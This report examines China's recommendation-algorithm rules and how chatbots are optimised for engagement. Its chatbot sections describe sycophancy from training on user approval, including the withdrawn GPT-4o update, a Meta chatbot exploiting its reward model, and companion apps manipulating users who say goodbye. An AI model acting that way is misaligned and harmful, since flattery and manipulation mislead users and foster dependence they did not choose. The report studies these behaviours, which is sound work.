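Officials can warn a company that breaches Article 8 and order it to correct the problem. If it refuses, or the case is serious, they suspend updates to the service and impose a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, unless a higher-ranking law sets its own penalty. The maximum is about $14,000, which is trivial for a platform with hundreds of millions of users. A suspension would do far more damage, because a feed with no new videos soon loses its audience. The provisions set no fine for breaching the duties to minors and refer officials to other laws.

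### What a filing reveals

Some providers must also file their algorithms with the CAC within ten working days of launching a service. The filing names the service and the type of algorithm, and includes a self-assessment and a description for the public. If the papers are complete, the CAC must accept them within 30 working days.

In practice, filing seems to be stricter than a clerical check. Cai Ming, a lawyer at the Chinese firm Guantao, writes in *“清朗行动”视角下的算法合规路径与实务参考* that companies must submit a detailed report on their safety management and pass a review before launch. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* found the procedures poorly formalised and constantly changing. Liu Tianlong (2025), in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, argues that both the legal status of filing and the limits on what companies must disclose are unclear.

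The CAC published the first 30 filings in August 2022. Most were a single page with six short answers. *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) gives the example of the trending list on Weibo, a social media platform. Its filing describes a formula that an outsider could have guessed, in which search, discussion and sharing popularity are added together and the total is multiplied by an "interaction rate coefficient".

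The table compares the public descriptions of Youku's personalised recommendation algorithm, which suggests videos on a streaming site, and Gaode's, which suggests places on a map.

| | Youku | Gaode |
|---|---|---|
| Filing number | 网信算备110108381509702220011号 | 网信算备110114919700102220017号 |
| Data used | Gender, age, region, viewing and search records | Device information, logs and other data users have authorised |
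| What it predicts | Preferences of groups of users | Preferences of groups of users |
| How it ranks | By likely interest | By likely interest or relevance |
| How it adjusts | Continuously, from browsing behaviour | Continuously, from behaviour in the app |
| Weight given to time spent | Not stated | Not stated |

Both services belong to Alibaba, which probably explains why some sentences in their descriptions are almost identical. Readers can learn little about whether either service is addictive from a description that fits a video feed and a restaurant map equally well.

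To tell whether a feed is tuned for time spent, a regulator would need to know how the software scores each item. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, describe the scoring at one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has more than 400 million daily users. The software predicts how long a user will watch each video and whether the user will like or share it. It then combines these predictions using weights that reflect the company's business goals. Leaving out shares, a simplified version is

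score = *a* × predicted seconds watched + *b* × probability of a like

Suppose the software predicts that a user will watch video A for 60 seconds and video B for 30, with a 2% chance of liking A and a 10% chance of liking B. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 100, A ranks higher, with 62 points to B's 40. If *b* is 1,000 instead, B ranks higher, with 130 points to A's 80. Youku's description would fit both settings, although the first favours time spent much more than the second.

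Companies also give the CAC unpublished information. Sheehan and Du found in the registry's user manual that companies must list every dataset used to train the model, state whether the algorithm uses biometric or other personal data, and upload a security self-assessment. Other sections cover "algorithm strategy" and risk prevention, but the manual does not show what companies must enter in them. Filing does not appear to give officials access to the code. Sheehan and Du also cite a report that employees of ByteDance, Douyin's owner, had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to CAC officials at a meeting.

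A registry entry's public part cannot show that a feed is tuned for time spent, and the confidential part would show it only if the company chose to explain its weights or a form required it to. The registry does give the CAC a list of companies and algorithms to ask about, but the power to inspect is more useful. Article 28 requires providers to keep logs and give officials technical and data support during an inspection.

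### The clean-up campaigns

The CAC enforces these rules partly through campaigns, in which it lists problems and gives companies a deadline to fix them. It announced one on algorithms in April 2022, a month after the provisions took effect, in a notice that DigiChina translates as *Notice on Conducting the ‘Clear 2022 Comprehensive Governance of Algorithms’ Special Action* (2022).

A larger campaign ran from November 2024 to 14 February 2025. Its targets included repetitive feeds, manipulated trending lists, algorithms that harm delivery workers and prices that vary with a customer's data. According to The Standard's *China launches campaign to enhance governance over algorithm issues* (2024), companies examined themselves until the end of December, officials verified the results in January, and a final assessment followed.

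The campaign's checklist, which Cai summarises, filled some gaps in the 2022 provisions. Switching off recommendations must not stop people from using the app normally, and platforms must not keep showing pop-ups that ask users to switch them back on. Users can skip choosing interest tags, and pressing "not interested" must reduce similar content. Platforms also need a mechanism to prevent addiction and must report on its results. But the checklist, as Cai describes it, gives no measure of addiction or target for reducing it.

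Platforms responded quickly. In January 2025 Douyin promised ten transparency measures, according to Global Times' *Douyin to launch safety & trust center to boost algorithm transparency* (2025). In March it opened a website explaining how its algorithm predicts what users will do, according to TechNode's *ByteDance's Douyin reveals algorithm amid government push to tackle online platform issues* (2025). Douyin later added an interactive demonstration that lets visitors follow a video through the ranking process. Sixth Tone reports that Kuaishou, another short-video platform, gave users more control over their preferences and a way to opt out of algorithmic tracking.

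Dou (2025), in *Douyin, Xiaohongshu, Other Platforms Tweak Algorithms as China Cracks Down*, reports the CAC's assessment from May 2025. Douyin now let people review what they had recently watched and adjust their preferences, and the lifestyle app Xiaohongshu had added an "Explore More" button. But a CAC official said that some features were ineffective and that feeds still fell short of public expectations. Dou mentions no fines for addiction or anything else.

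These changes mostly make feeds more varied, which is a doubtful remedy for compulsive use. Someone who tires of cooking videos might put the phone down, but may keep scrolling if the feed moves on to football and comedy.

Luo and colleagues report an experiment in which encouraging users to go to bed increased their late-night use. In the week from 29 April 2022, the platform they studied gave a ranking boost between 1 and 5 a.m. to clips in which celebrities urged viewers to go to bed. The researchers compared 100,000 users who were eligible for the boost with 100,000 who were not. Late-night use rose by 14.75% in the eligible group and total use by 2.18%, and use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended. The researchers' explanation is that some users liked celebrity videos more than the software had estimated, and that their reactions to the clips corrected the estimate, so the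 software recommended more celebrity content.

The effect is surprisingly large. Only 18% of the eligible group received a clip, compared with 2% of the others, and the platform boosted no more than one clip per user. If the clips account for the whole rise, a single video of under 30 seconds increased daily use by roughly 14 minutes among people who saw it because of the boost. Even if the true effect was smaller, the experiment is a reason not to judge an anti-addiction feature by its purpose. A platform could pass the checklist by listing sleep reminders as its prevention mechanism, even if people who saw them stayed up later.

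### Whether people switch personalisation off

There seems to be no public figure for how many people in China turn off algorithmic recommendations, or for how much their app use changes afterwards. ByteDance's 2025 social responsibility report included a supplement on the social value of Douyin's algorithm, with eight positive cases. Huanqiu's *字节跳动发布2025企业社会责任报告,首次附刊《抖音算法社会价值报告》* (2026) gives no figures from the supplement on opting out or overuse.

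Experiments suggest that reducing personalisation would reduce people's use of a feed. In *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022), researchers paid one group of Douyin users to go without personalisation for four weeks and another to stop using the app. Afterwards, the first group used Douyin significantly less than a control group and reported working or studying more efficiently. The second group's use did not change significantly, and their mental health was worse. The abstract gives no effect sizes.

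The trial's registration, Gao (2022), *A Field Experiment on Douyin Usage*, shows that participants turned off personalisation by logging out of their accounts. That is a bigger change than using the switch, because they also lose contact with friends and the accounts they follow. The feed may also be worse when they return, since the software has missed a month of their behaviour. If so, they might use it less because it is dull, even if their self-control is no better. The team planned a second experiment for December 2024 to January 2025. The plan, *Algorithmic Personalization and Digital Addiction* (Gao, Gao and colleagues), includes a question on whether the recommendations had become less engaging. The team has not posted results with the plan.

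A Dutch study, *For you vs. for everyone* (2025), came closer to testing the feed alone. It followed 88 TikTok users through a normal week and then a week with a less personalised feed. In the second week they opened the app less often, spent less time on it and had more control over their use, but also enjoyed it less. Everyone had the normal feed first, so some of the change could have come from taking part in a study or from differences between the weeks.

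None of these experiments shows how many people would switch personalisation off without being paid or asked to. Gao, Lyu and Meng (2025) registered a trial, *How Different Information Nudges Influence Users to Disable Douyin’s Personalized Recommendation Algorithm*, to test whether information persuades people to switch it off. They planned to tell two groups of 400 Douyin users about the possible benefits, give a third group unrelated information, and check everyone's settings through screenshots. The registration contains no results.

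Platforms could answer the question from their own records. They would need to release the share of users who switch personalisation off, how soon they switch it back on, and their daily use before and after. A simple before-and-after comparison would mislead, because people who opt out may already be trying to cut down. A platform could instead show a prominent reminder of the switch to a random group and calculate

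effect of switching off = difference in average use ÷ difference in share switched off

For example, if the reminder raised the share of users who switched off recommendations from 2% to 7%, and average use fell by one minute a day, those who switched off because of the reminder cut their use by an average of 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 minutes a day. This assumes that the reminder reduced use only by getting people to switch off recommendations. Phone-level data would also be needed to see whether they spent those 20 minutes on another app.

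### When a feed induces addiction

Suppose people spend an average of 90 minutes a day on each of two feeds. Users of feed A are glad they spent the time. Many users of feed B wish they had stopped earlier, have tried to cut down and are losing sleep. A rule based on hours would treat the feeds alike, but Article 8 should treat them differently if addiction means compulsive use.

"Inducing" could refer to the company's intention or to the feed's effect. If it refers to intention, an inspector would look for documents or ranking weights showing that the company pursued use it knew people regretted. But a company could produce feed B unintentionally by maximising likes. Article 8 also requires companies to assess results, which suggests that effects matter too.

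An effects test needs a comparison, because some people would use any feed compulsively. Let *C* be the share of users whose use is compulsive. The amount a feed induces is then

induced compulsive use = *C*(company's feed) − *C*(reference feed)

when the platform assigns people to the two feeds at random. Here are some invented figures for the two feeds:

| | Feed A | Feed B |
|---|---|---|
| Average daily use | 90 minutes | 90 minutes |
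| Compulsive users on the company's feed | 4% | 12% |
| Compulsive users on the reference feed | 3% | 3% |
| Induced by the feed | 1 point | 9 points |

By the usual statistical standards, an auditor would need survey answers from about 130 people on each version to detect feed B's effect and about 5,300 on each to detect feed A's. A large platform could easily collect that many answers in either case.

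The survey is harder to get right than the sample size. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) asked 1,590 people recruited online six standard questions about addiction, and asked directly whether they felt addicted to TikTok. It classified 27% of them as highly likely to be addicted, and 39% of those aged 18 to 24. Those shares are many times higher than most estimates for gaming disorder. TikTok may be more addictive than games, but a looser threshold and an unrepresentative sample could also produce the difference. An auditor would have to use the same questions and threshold for both feeds, and a company facing penalties would have an incentive to argue for a stricter threshold.

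Auditors can also observe whether people limit their own use when given the chance. *Digital addiction* (Hamilton Project, 2026) describes an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song with 1,933 participants. Some received a phone function that let them set daily limits on each app, which they usually could not override immediately. Others received $2.50 for each hour they cut from their social media use. According to the Hamilton Project, participants were willing to pay to keep the limit function after the experiment. Using less social media reduced signs of addiction, such as losing sleep or using the phone for longer than intended.

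Someone who regrets using feed B might pay for a limit, but someone content with feed A has little reason to. Researchers could therefore use demand for limits to tell the two feeds apart without asking anyone whether they are addicted. However, neither demand for limits nor ratings of enjoyment would identify people who don't realise they have a problem. In the Dutch study, the more personalised feed was both more enjoyable and harder to control, so a real feed can resemble A and B at once.

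Outsiders would struggle to run these tests. Zhang, Yan and Zhang (2024), in *如何实现“黑箱”下的算法治理？*, recorded what platforms recommended and found measurable differences. They propose that regulators test feeds this way at scale, without opening the algorithm. But such tests reveal only what a platform shows, and automated test accounts cannot reveal effects on users, such as lost sleep. The results can also become outdated quickly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that watching only part of a video had little effect on later recommendations, whereas earlier audits had found little further effect from watching beyond 75%.

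An auditor could measure induced compulsive use only if the platform cooperated or was ordered to. Regulators would still have to choose the reference feed, the survey threshold and the size of effect that breaks the law. They would also have to decide how long a test should run, since a problem that develops over a year may not show up in a month. The 2022 provisions don't specify any of these, and the 2026 duty not to design AI for emotional dependence raises similar questions.

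### Informal pressure and control of content

A vague rule can still be useful to a regulator who does not need to win in court. The CAC did not have to prove that Douyin's feed was addictive before Douyin promised ten changes. Vague wording also covers designs that nobody had thought of when the agencies wrote the rule. And a company cannot comply by staying just below a published threshold. Sheehan and Du compare the registry to China's early internet controls, which looked clumsy until the government learned enough to tighten them.

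The drawback is that companies make the changes that officials appear to care about and that are easy to demonstrate. Officials can see an explanatory website within weeks, but not a fall in the number of people who regret how they spent their evenings. In its report on its governance in 2024, Douyin announced that views of "improper speech" had fallen by 63%, a figure that measures content, not compulsive use.

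The provisions also serve political control. Article 6 requires providers to promote "mainstream value orientations" and spread "positive energy", and Article 11 extends this to home pages, trending lists and pop-ups. The duty to file applies to services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, whether or not they are addictive. Officials evidently read this test broadly, since a map app has filed, but it remains a strange way to choose which algorithms to examine for addiction. *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening Overall Governance of Internet Information Service Algorithms* (2021), the nine-agency policy that preceded the provisions, also stressed party-state priorities, as DigiChina notes in its translation.

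The same mixture appeared in the later campaign. *Beijing renews crackdown on Chinese tech companies' use of algorithms* (Li, 2024) reports that the campaign aimed to make companies promote "healthy content" as well as break up information bubbles. At a CAC-hosted session on algorithms in March 2025, Weibo's chief executive said that news organisations had supplied 96% of the current-affairs topics on its trending list in 2024. Weibo also gives extra weight to original posts that these organisations label. Because the state licenses online news in China, this gives official versions of events an advantage over those of ordinary users.

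A ban on addictive design does not depend on state control of content, and Articles 8 and 17 would make sense without Articles 6 and 11. But both involve changing the weights in a ranking formula. An official who can order a platform to give less weight to viewing time can also order it to give more weight to state media, and users would find it hard to tell from the feed which order the platform had received.

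## How chatbots come to be optimised for engagement, and what heavy use does

A chatbot writes every reply itself, while a video feed can only choose among existing videos. A chatbot company that wants people to stay longer can therefore change the conversation as well as the app around it. This applies to both companion AI, offered for continuing emotional or social interaction, and assistant AI, offered for tasks and questions.

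### How users' reactions become a reward

Companies usually start with a model that has learned to predict text, train it on examples of good replies, and then use reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this last stage, in which the model writes replies, reward signals rate them, and training makes higher-rated replies more likely. OpenAI combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and popular with users, and the weight of each one affects how the chatbot behaves. Training favours engagement when a reward signal predicts whether a reply will keep people talking or bring them back.

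Chai Research, which runs a companion app, published an early example. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, trained a reward model, which is software that scores replies, on records of the app's conversations. Their most successful version estimated

reward = P(the user keeps chatting and does not ask for a different reply)

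The labels came from ordinary use, so the company did not have to pay anyone to rate replies. The chatbot then drafted four replies to each message, and the app showed the one with the highest score. For example, if a user wrote that work went badly and the drafts scored 0.48, 0.55, 0.62 and 0.71, the user would see only the one that scored 0.71.

The researchers gave separate groups of new users the same chatbot with different reward models and followed them for 30 days. The table shows the change relative to the chatbot without a reward model.

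| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10% of new users would otherwise have been active on day 30, the best reward model would have raised that to about 13%.

Rewarding chatbots for replies that kept people chatting lengthened conversations the most but raised user retention the least. Perhaps people answer replies that annoy or confuse them but then don't come back.

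Star ratings were less useful to the company. Using a reward model that predicted which replies would get the top rating lengthened conversations by only about 1%, which is indistinguishable from no change. Users already gave the top rating to 84% of the replies they rated, so the ratings did little to separate good replies from excellent ones.

The paper is rough, with a few results still given as the placeholder "X%", but the retention test was large and ran on a real app. The test did not measure whether users were glad of the extra time, and longer use alone does not show that they were.

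### Choosing the version that people use most

Companies can also release several versions of a chatbot and keep the one that people use most. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta did this with the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After the public launch in July 2024, Meta tested each of eight new versions against its predecessor for a week, measuring how regularly and how much people used the characters. Seven of the eight increased both, regularity by up to 8.8% and amount of use by up to 19.4%.

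Meta had annotators rank pairs of replies by how engaging they were and trained a reward model to predict the rankings, instead of training the chatbot directly on these figures. This worked only up to a point. On users' conversations, the reward model scored the twelfth version higher than its predecessor 70.7% of the time, yet people used the twelfth version 2.9% less. The engineers concluded that they had trained the chatbot to exploit the reward model's mistakes, and afterwards kept this rate below 65%.

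A company can optimise for engagement without training a model. Ash, a mental-health chatbot from Slingshot AI, follows a system prompt, written instructions that the model receives with each conversation. Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, used AI agents to analyse conversations and rewrite the prompt. In each of eight rounds, they tested the rewrites on users for about 48 hours and kept whichever brought the most people back the next day. Next-day retention rose by an estimated 13.2% over the eight rounds. The raw figure was 29.4%, but choosing the best result in every round exaggerates the gain.

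Zhu and colleagues defend this target by arguing that people have to return before the app can help them, and that heavier use of Ash is associated with greater improvement in depression symptoms. That association may partly reflect people being more willing to continue when they feel better. Slingshot had clinicians review the new prompts and rejected any that did worse on tests of safety or sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily).

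Product features can increase engagement too. One version of Meta's characters began sending unrequested images, and regularity of use rose by 2.1%, though this version also had other improvements. Memory lets a chatbot return to something a user mentioned last week. A persona gives the user a particular character to come back to, and some people grow very attached to it. Users reported something like grief when the companion app Replika removed its erotic role-play, according to *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025). Notifications can restart a conversation that the user has left, and a chatbot can tailor them to events in the user's life. There is less public evidence on how much memory and notifications add to engagement.

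How a company makes money affects which kind of engagement it wants. Advertising brings in more money the longer people stay. With a flat subscription, extra use raises the company's computing costs without raising its revenue, but the company still benefits from keeping people attached enough to renew.

### Flattery as a side effect

Training a chatbot to win approval can make it sycophantic. Meta's engineers ran into this problem when they trained its general assistant partly on the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that users give to about one reply in a thousand. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that they chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. They trained two versions, one with three times as much weight on hearts as the other. In live tests, hearts rose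 by 9.7% with the lower weight and 28% with the higher one. But both versions scored worse on safety than a version without the heart reward, and the one with the higher weight also lost more helpfulness. When the engineers optimised too strongly for hearts, the model began to repeat closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because users often give a heart as they sign off.

Nie and colleagues found a similar bias in thumbs-up reactions, which tend to come at the end of a conversation, along with thanks and good wishes. They therefore used predicted thumbs-ups to help select training examples, but not as a direct reward.

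OpenAI had already used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward signal in an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. It released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In its first account, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to the same source.

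OpenAI later explained why its checks had failed. Some expert testers had thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy before release, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Managers trusted the users' reactions over the testers' doubts. OpenAI also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

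A thumbs-up measures approval, not time spent, and OpenAI's account does not describe any plan to lengthen conversations. But in the data that Han and colleagues analysed, a first-day share of thumbs-up reactions that was ten percentage points higher was associated with 5% higher odds of being active in the second week. Training for approval may therefore raise engagement even if nobody intends it to.

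A New York Times investigation found that OpenAI had optimised ChatGPT to increase how much people interacted with it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*. This suggests that the company pursued engagement deliberately. The reporters identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with the chatbot. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases cannot show how common such crises are, or how many would have happened anyway.

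OpenAI says that it does not try to hold people's attention. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), it said it cared more about whether people did what they came for than about time spent or clicks. It also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. But it said in the same statement that it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it treats as a sign of usefulness. Return visits often are a sign of usefulness, but people also return to things they are trying to give up. OpenAI did not say in the statement whether return visits influence training.

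### Replies to a goodbye

Some companion apps try to keep people talking after they say they are leaving. De Freitas and colleagues tested six apps, running 200 conversations on each with GPT-4o playing the user. After four exchanges GPT-4o said goodbye, and two of the researchers judged whether the app's reply was emotionally manipulative.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye | Carried advertising |
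|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% | Yes |
| Talkie | 57% | Yes |
| Replika | 31% | No |
| Character.ai | 26.5% | No |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No |

The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. In other replies, the chatbot claimed it would suffer, hinted at something the user would miss, or described physically holding the user back. The paper's overall figure of 37% excludes Flourish, a well-being app run by a public benefit corporation. Including it lowers the rate to 31%.

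These are shares of goodbyes, not of conversations. In three sets of real conversations that the researchers examined, people said goodbye only 12% to 23% of the time. If people said goodbye as often on the five apps that gave manipulative replies, such replies would appear in about 4% to 9% of conversations. The risk may be higher for the most engaged users, because people said goodbye more often in longer conversations.

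The test does not show that companies planned these replies. Users created many of the popular characters on these apps, and one written as possessive may object when a user leaves. Training with a reward model that predicts whether people will keep chatting could also make such replies more common without anyone intending it. But Chai, which had published that method, had the lowest rate of the five. Advertising does not explain the pattern well either, since Chai also carried ads.

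To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Those who received a polite farewell stayed for another 16 seconds on average, while those who received "before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed for 98 seconds. The second group also sent an average of 3.60 further messages instead of 0.23, which appears to be the source of the paper's headline claim of a 14-fold increase, though they stayed only 82 seconds longer.

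Curiosity explained the effect of the hint, and anger explained part of the effect of pushier replies, as people wrote back to object. Enjoyment did not explain the extra engagement. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing after a manipulative reply. About three-quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% answered politely, some of them reassuring the chatbot.

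This is unusually direct evidence of engagement people did not want, though one short conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot cannot show compulsive use. In a final experiment, the same tactics made people more inclined to stop using the app and criticise it to others. A company might therefore keep these tactics if it judged its chatbot by session length, but drop them if it measured retention after a month.

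### Loneliness as a cause and an effect

Lonely people have more reason to talk to a chatbot, so heavy users would probably be lonelier than average even if chatbots did no harm. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) cites research in which people turned to AI companions because they felt lonely, and continued use could then distance them further from other people.

In the largest trial to examine this, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

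People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the study lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and more prone to problematic use, and they socialised less. The researchers adjusted for people's starting scores but did not assign how long each person used the chatbot, so the adjustment cannot rule out reverse causation. For example, someone whose relationship ends in the second week may become lonelier and also chat more.

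On average, participants' loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and so did their time with other people. The study had no group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes. It also provides little evidence about very heavy use, because the average participant spent just over five minutes a day with ChatGPT and nobody averaged more than 28 minutes.

The voice results suggest that a more engaging chatbot may not be more harmful. People used the expressive voice for 6.2 minutes a day and text for 4.4, but at the same level of use, those with the expressive voice were less lonely and less dependent than those using text. Part of this difference could be an artefact, because the voice itself led people to talk for longer, so voice and text users with equal daily use may be different kinds of people. The advantages of voice also disappeared among those who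 used it most.

Asking people to stop using AI is a more direct test. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) compared people who gave up AI with a control group and found both effects named in its title. The benefit was larger for people who had had a ChatGPT account for longer, but no larger for people who used AI for more minutes a day. If more time with AI steadily increased loneliness, the heaviest users should have gained the most from stopping. They did not, which suggests that part of the link between heavy use and loneliness in the MIT and OpenAI trial reflects who chooses to chat more. However, participants estimated their own daily use, and errors in those estimates could hide a real difference. They also knew that they had given up AI, which may have prompted some to see friends.

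Evidence on longer-term effects comes mainly from surveys. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.ai, and 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower well-being, and less contact with people accounted for the link. This is consistent with companions displacing human company, but people who were already losing touch with friends might also have kept using a companion for longer. The researchers corrected statistically for the many people who dropped out, but no correction can fully replace the missing answers.

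*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) altered a model's internal activity to make its replies more or less relationship-seeking, and randomly assigned which version people used over 20 daily sessions. The effects depended on how strongly the model was altered and how long people had used it. Because the assignment was random, differences between the groups came from the chatbot's design, not from who chose to use it.

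Other trials find benefits. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes experiments in which talking to an AI companion temporarily relieved loneliness. It helped more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or using a task-based assistant, and about as much as talking to a stranger. In a six-week study, students who received a wellness companion reported better well-being than those who did not. But in another study, daily texting with a randomly assigned fellow participant reduced loneliness more than texting with a chatbot. The human pairs had met briefly beforehand, which may have given them an advantage.

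The effect therefore depends largely on what the chatbot replaces. An hour with a companion may help someone who would otherwise have spent it alone watching videos, but may harm someone who would have spent it with a friend. The type of chatbot matters too. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, another review, finds stronger evidence for chatbots that deliver structured therapy than for general companions. It treats dependence and displacement as documented in some groups of users, but finds no estimate of how much of either chatbots cause across the population.

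### How chatbots differ from games and feeds

| | Online game | Recommendation feed | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user receives | Largely the same game as other players | Existing items in a personal order | New replies written for one person |
| What the software can respond to | Moves and purchases | Viewing, searches and reactions | Anything the user tells it, as well as behaviour |
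| Main purposes | Play | Entertainment and information | Work, study, advice, entertainment and company |
| Natural stopping points | End of a match or level | End of an item, though the feed continues | None built into the conversation |
| Where it can run | Usually needs a company's servers | Needs a company's servers | A company's servers or the user's own device |

A chatbot adapts to one person within a single conversation. If a user mentions having had a bad week, the next reply can respond to that, while a feed has to infer it from what the person watches. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, text users and the chatbot disclosed personal information at similar levels, which Fang and colleagues interpret as mirroring. Feeds and most games don't have this kind of exchange.

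People use the same chatbot for both work and company. According to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, about 73% of ChatGPT messages were probably unrelated to work by July 2025, up from roughly half in mid-2024. The most common personal uses were practical guidance and looking things up, and most personal messages were not for companionship. But one conversation can move from a cover letter to the fear of losing a job, and *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* notes that emotional use is no longer confined to companion apps. Nor does the topic reliably predict attachment. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, emotional dependence rose more steeply with daily use among people assigned impersonal topics than among those who chose their own.

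A conversation with a chatbot has no natural breaks like the end of a match in a game or of a video in a feed. Each reply can lead to another, and the exchange stops only when the user stops, reaches a message limit or loses the connection. Leaving can also feel like a social act, as users show when they reply politely to a chatbot's manipulative farewell.

People can download some chatbot models and run them without a company's servers. Chai's 2023 chatbot used GPT-J, an openly available model with six billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. At two bytes each, the parameters take up 12 gigabytes, which fits on a good gaming computer. Compressed to half a byte each, they take up three gigabytes, which fits on many recent phones. An online game needs a server to connect its players, and a feed needs a supply of new videos, but a downloaded model can continue a conversation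 offline. Its developer receives no record of the conversation and cannot change or withdraw the copy.

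## China's 2026 rules on emotional dependence on AI

The Interim Measures on anthropomorphic AI interaction services are China's first rules specifically for companion chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies issued them on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. They regulate companies that offer a service to the public, so they largely do not cover models that people download and run at home. The Measures do not limit how many hours an adult may spend with a chatbot.

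Many people could be affected. *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* (杨, 2026) cites data showing that mobile AI apps in China had 722 million monthly users at the end of 2025, and a survey in which close to 40% of young adults relied on AI for emotional connection every day. The survey figure comes from the research arm of Soul, a social networking app, and is probably less reliable.

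The government also wants companion AI to grow. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin, 2026), a social science journal article on the Measures, cites a 2025 State Council policy that calls for faster development of companionship apps. Article 6 of the Measures encourages companies to offer companionship for older people and care for children.

### Which services the Measures cover

Article 2 covers AI services that simulate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication, and offer the public in China continuing emotional interaction, such as care, companionship and support. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026), a commentary from the law firm Han Kun, treats "continuing" as the deciding word in most cases. The rules cover long-term companionship but not a single chat with a customer-service bot. Latham & Watkins considers the Measures unlikely to apply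 to services run from abroad, which the text does not mention.

The article excludes customer service, knowledge questions, work assistants, education and scientific research, but in City-Yuwa's translation, only if these services do not involve continuing emotional interaction. A company therefore cannot escape the rules just by calling its AI companion a work assistant. The Measures do not define "emotional interaction", and Dong and Wang criticise the term as too abstract to apply.

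### Flattery, dependence and goodbyes

Article 8 bars providers from catering excessively to users, inducing emotional dependence or addiction, and damaging users' real relationships. Translators disagree about whether a company must do all three to break the rule. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) joins them with "or", so flattery alone could be a breach. Latham & Watkins join them with "and", and City-Yuwa's version treats the dependence as a result of the catering. The Chinese summary by 段 and colleagues has no "or" before the phrase about damaging relationships, which favours the "and" reading.

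On that reading, officials would have to show that the chatbot flattered the user, that the user became dependent and that the user's relationships suffered. This chain has some experimental support. Dong and Wang cite a 2026 paper in *Science* in which Myra Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic AI promoted dependence and could make people less willing to repair relationships. Proving the chain for one user is much harder, since the relationships may have suffered first.

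Article 10 bars providers from making it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. It does not ban engagement optimisation itself. A company that scored replies by the chance that the user would keep chatting, as Chai's reward model did, could argue that its goal was longer conversations, not dependence. Officials would then need either internal documents that showed otherwise or evidence of harm under Article 8.

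The rule on leaving is far easier to enforce. Under Article 19, when a user asks to leave by clicking, speaking or typing a keyword, the provider must stop promptly and may not keep the user there by continuing the conversation. A chatbot that responds to such a request by hinting that it has something more to say, the tactic that worked best in the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, would clearly break this rule. An inspector could repeat their test by saying goodbye to an app 200 times and counting the manipulative replies. But the article doesn't specify what counts as asking to leave. "Exit" plainly counts, but "I should get some sleep" might not, so a provider could claim to comply even if its app recognised only the first.

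Article 13 requires chatbots to offer calming replies to users who show extreme emotion and encourage them to seek help. If a user clearly threatens suicide or self-harm, or is suffering a major financial loss, the provider must intervene and promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact. Article 12 therefore requires providers to ask users for such a contact, as well as their age, when they register.

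This duty covers adults too, so a chatbot company might contact a 40-year-old's sister about something the user wrote in private. That could save a life, but it could also lead people to hide suicidal thoughts from the chatbot or register a false contact.

### Who gets the two-hour reminder

Sources disagree about who gets the reminder. Latham & Watkins and Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* say it goes only to users who seem dependent, while 杨 says it goes to anyone who uses the service continuously for more than two hours.

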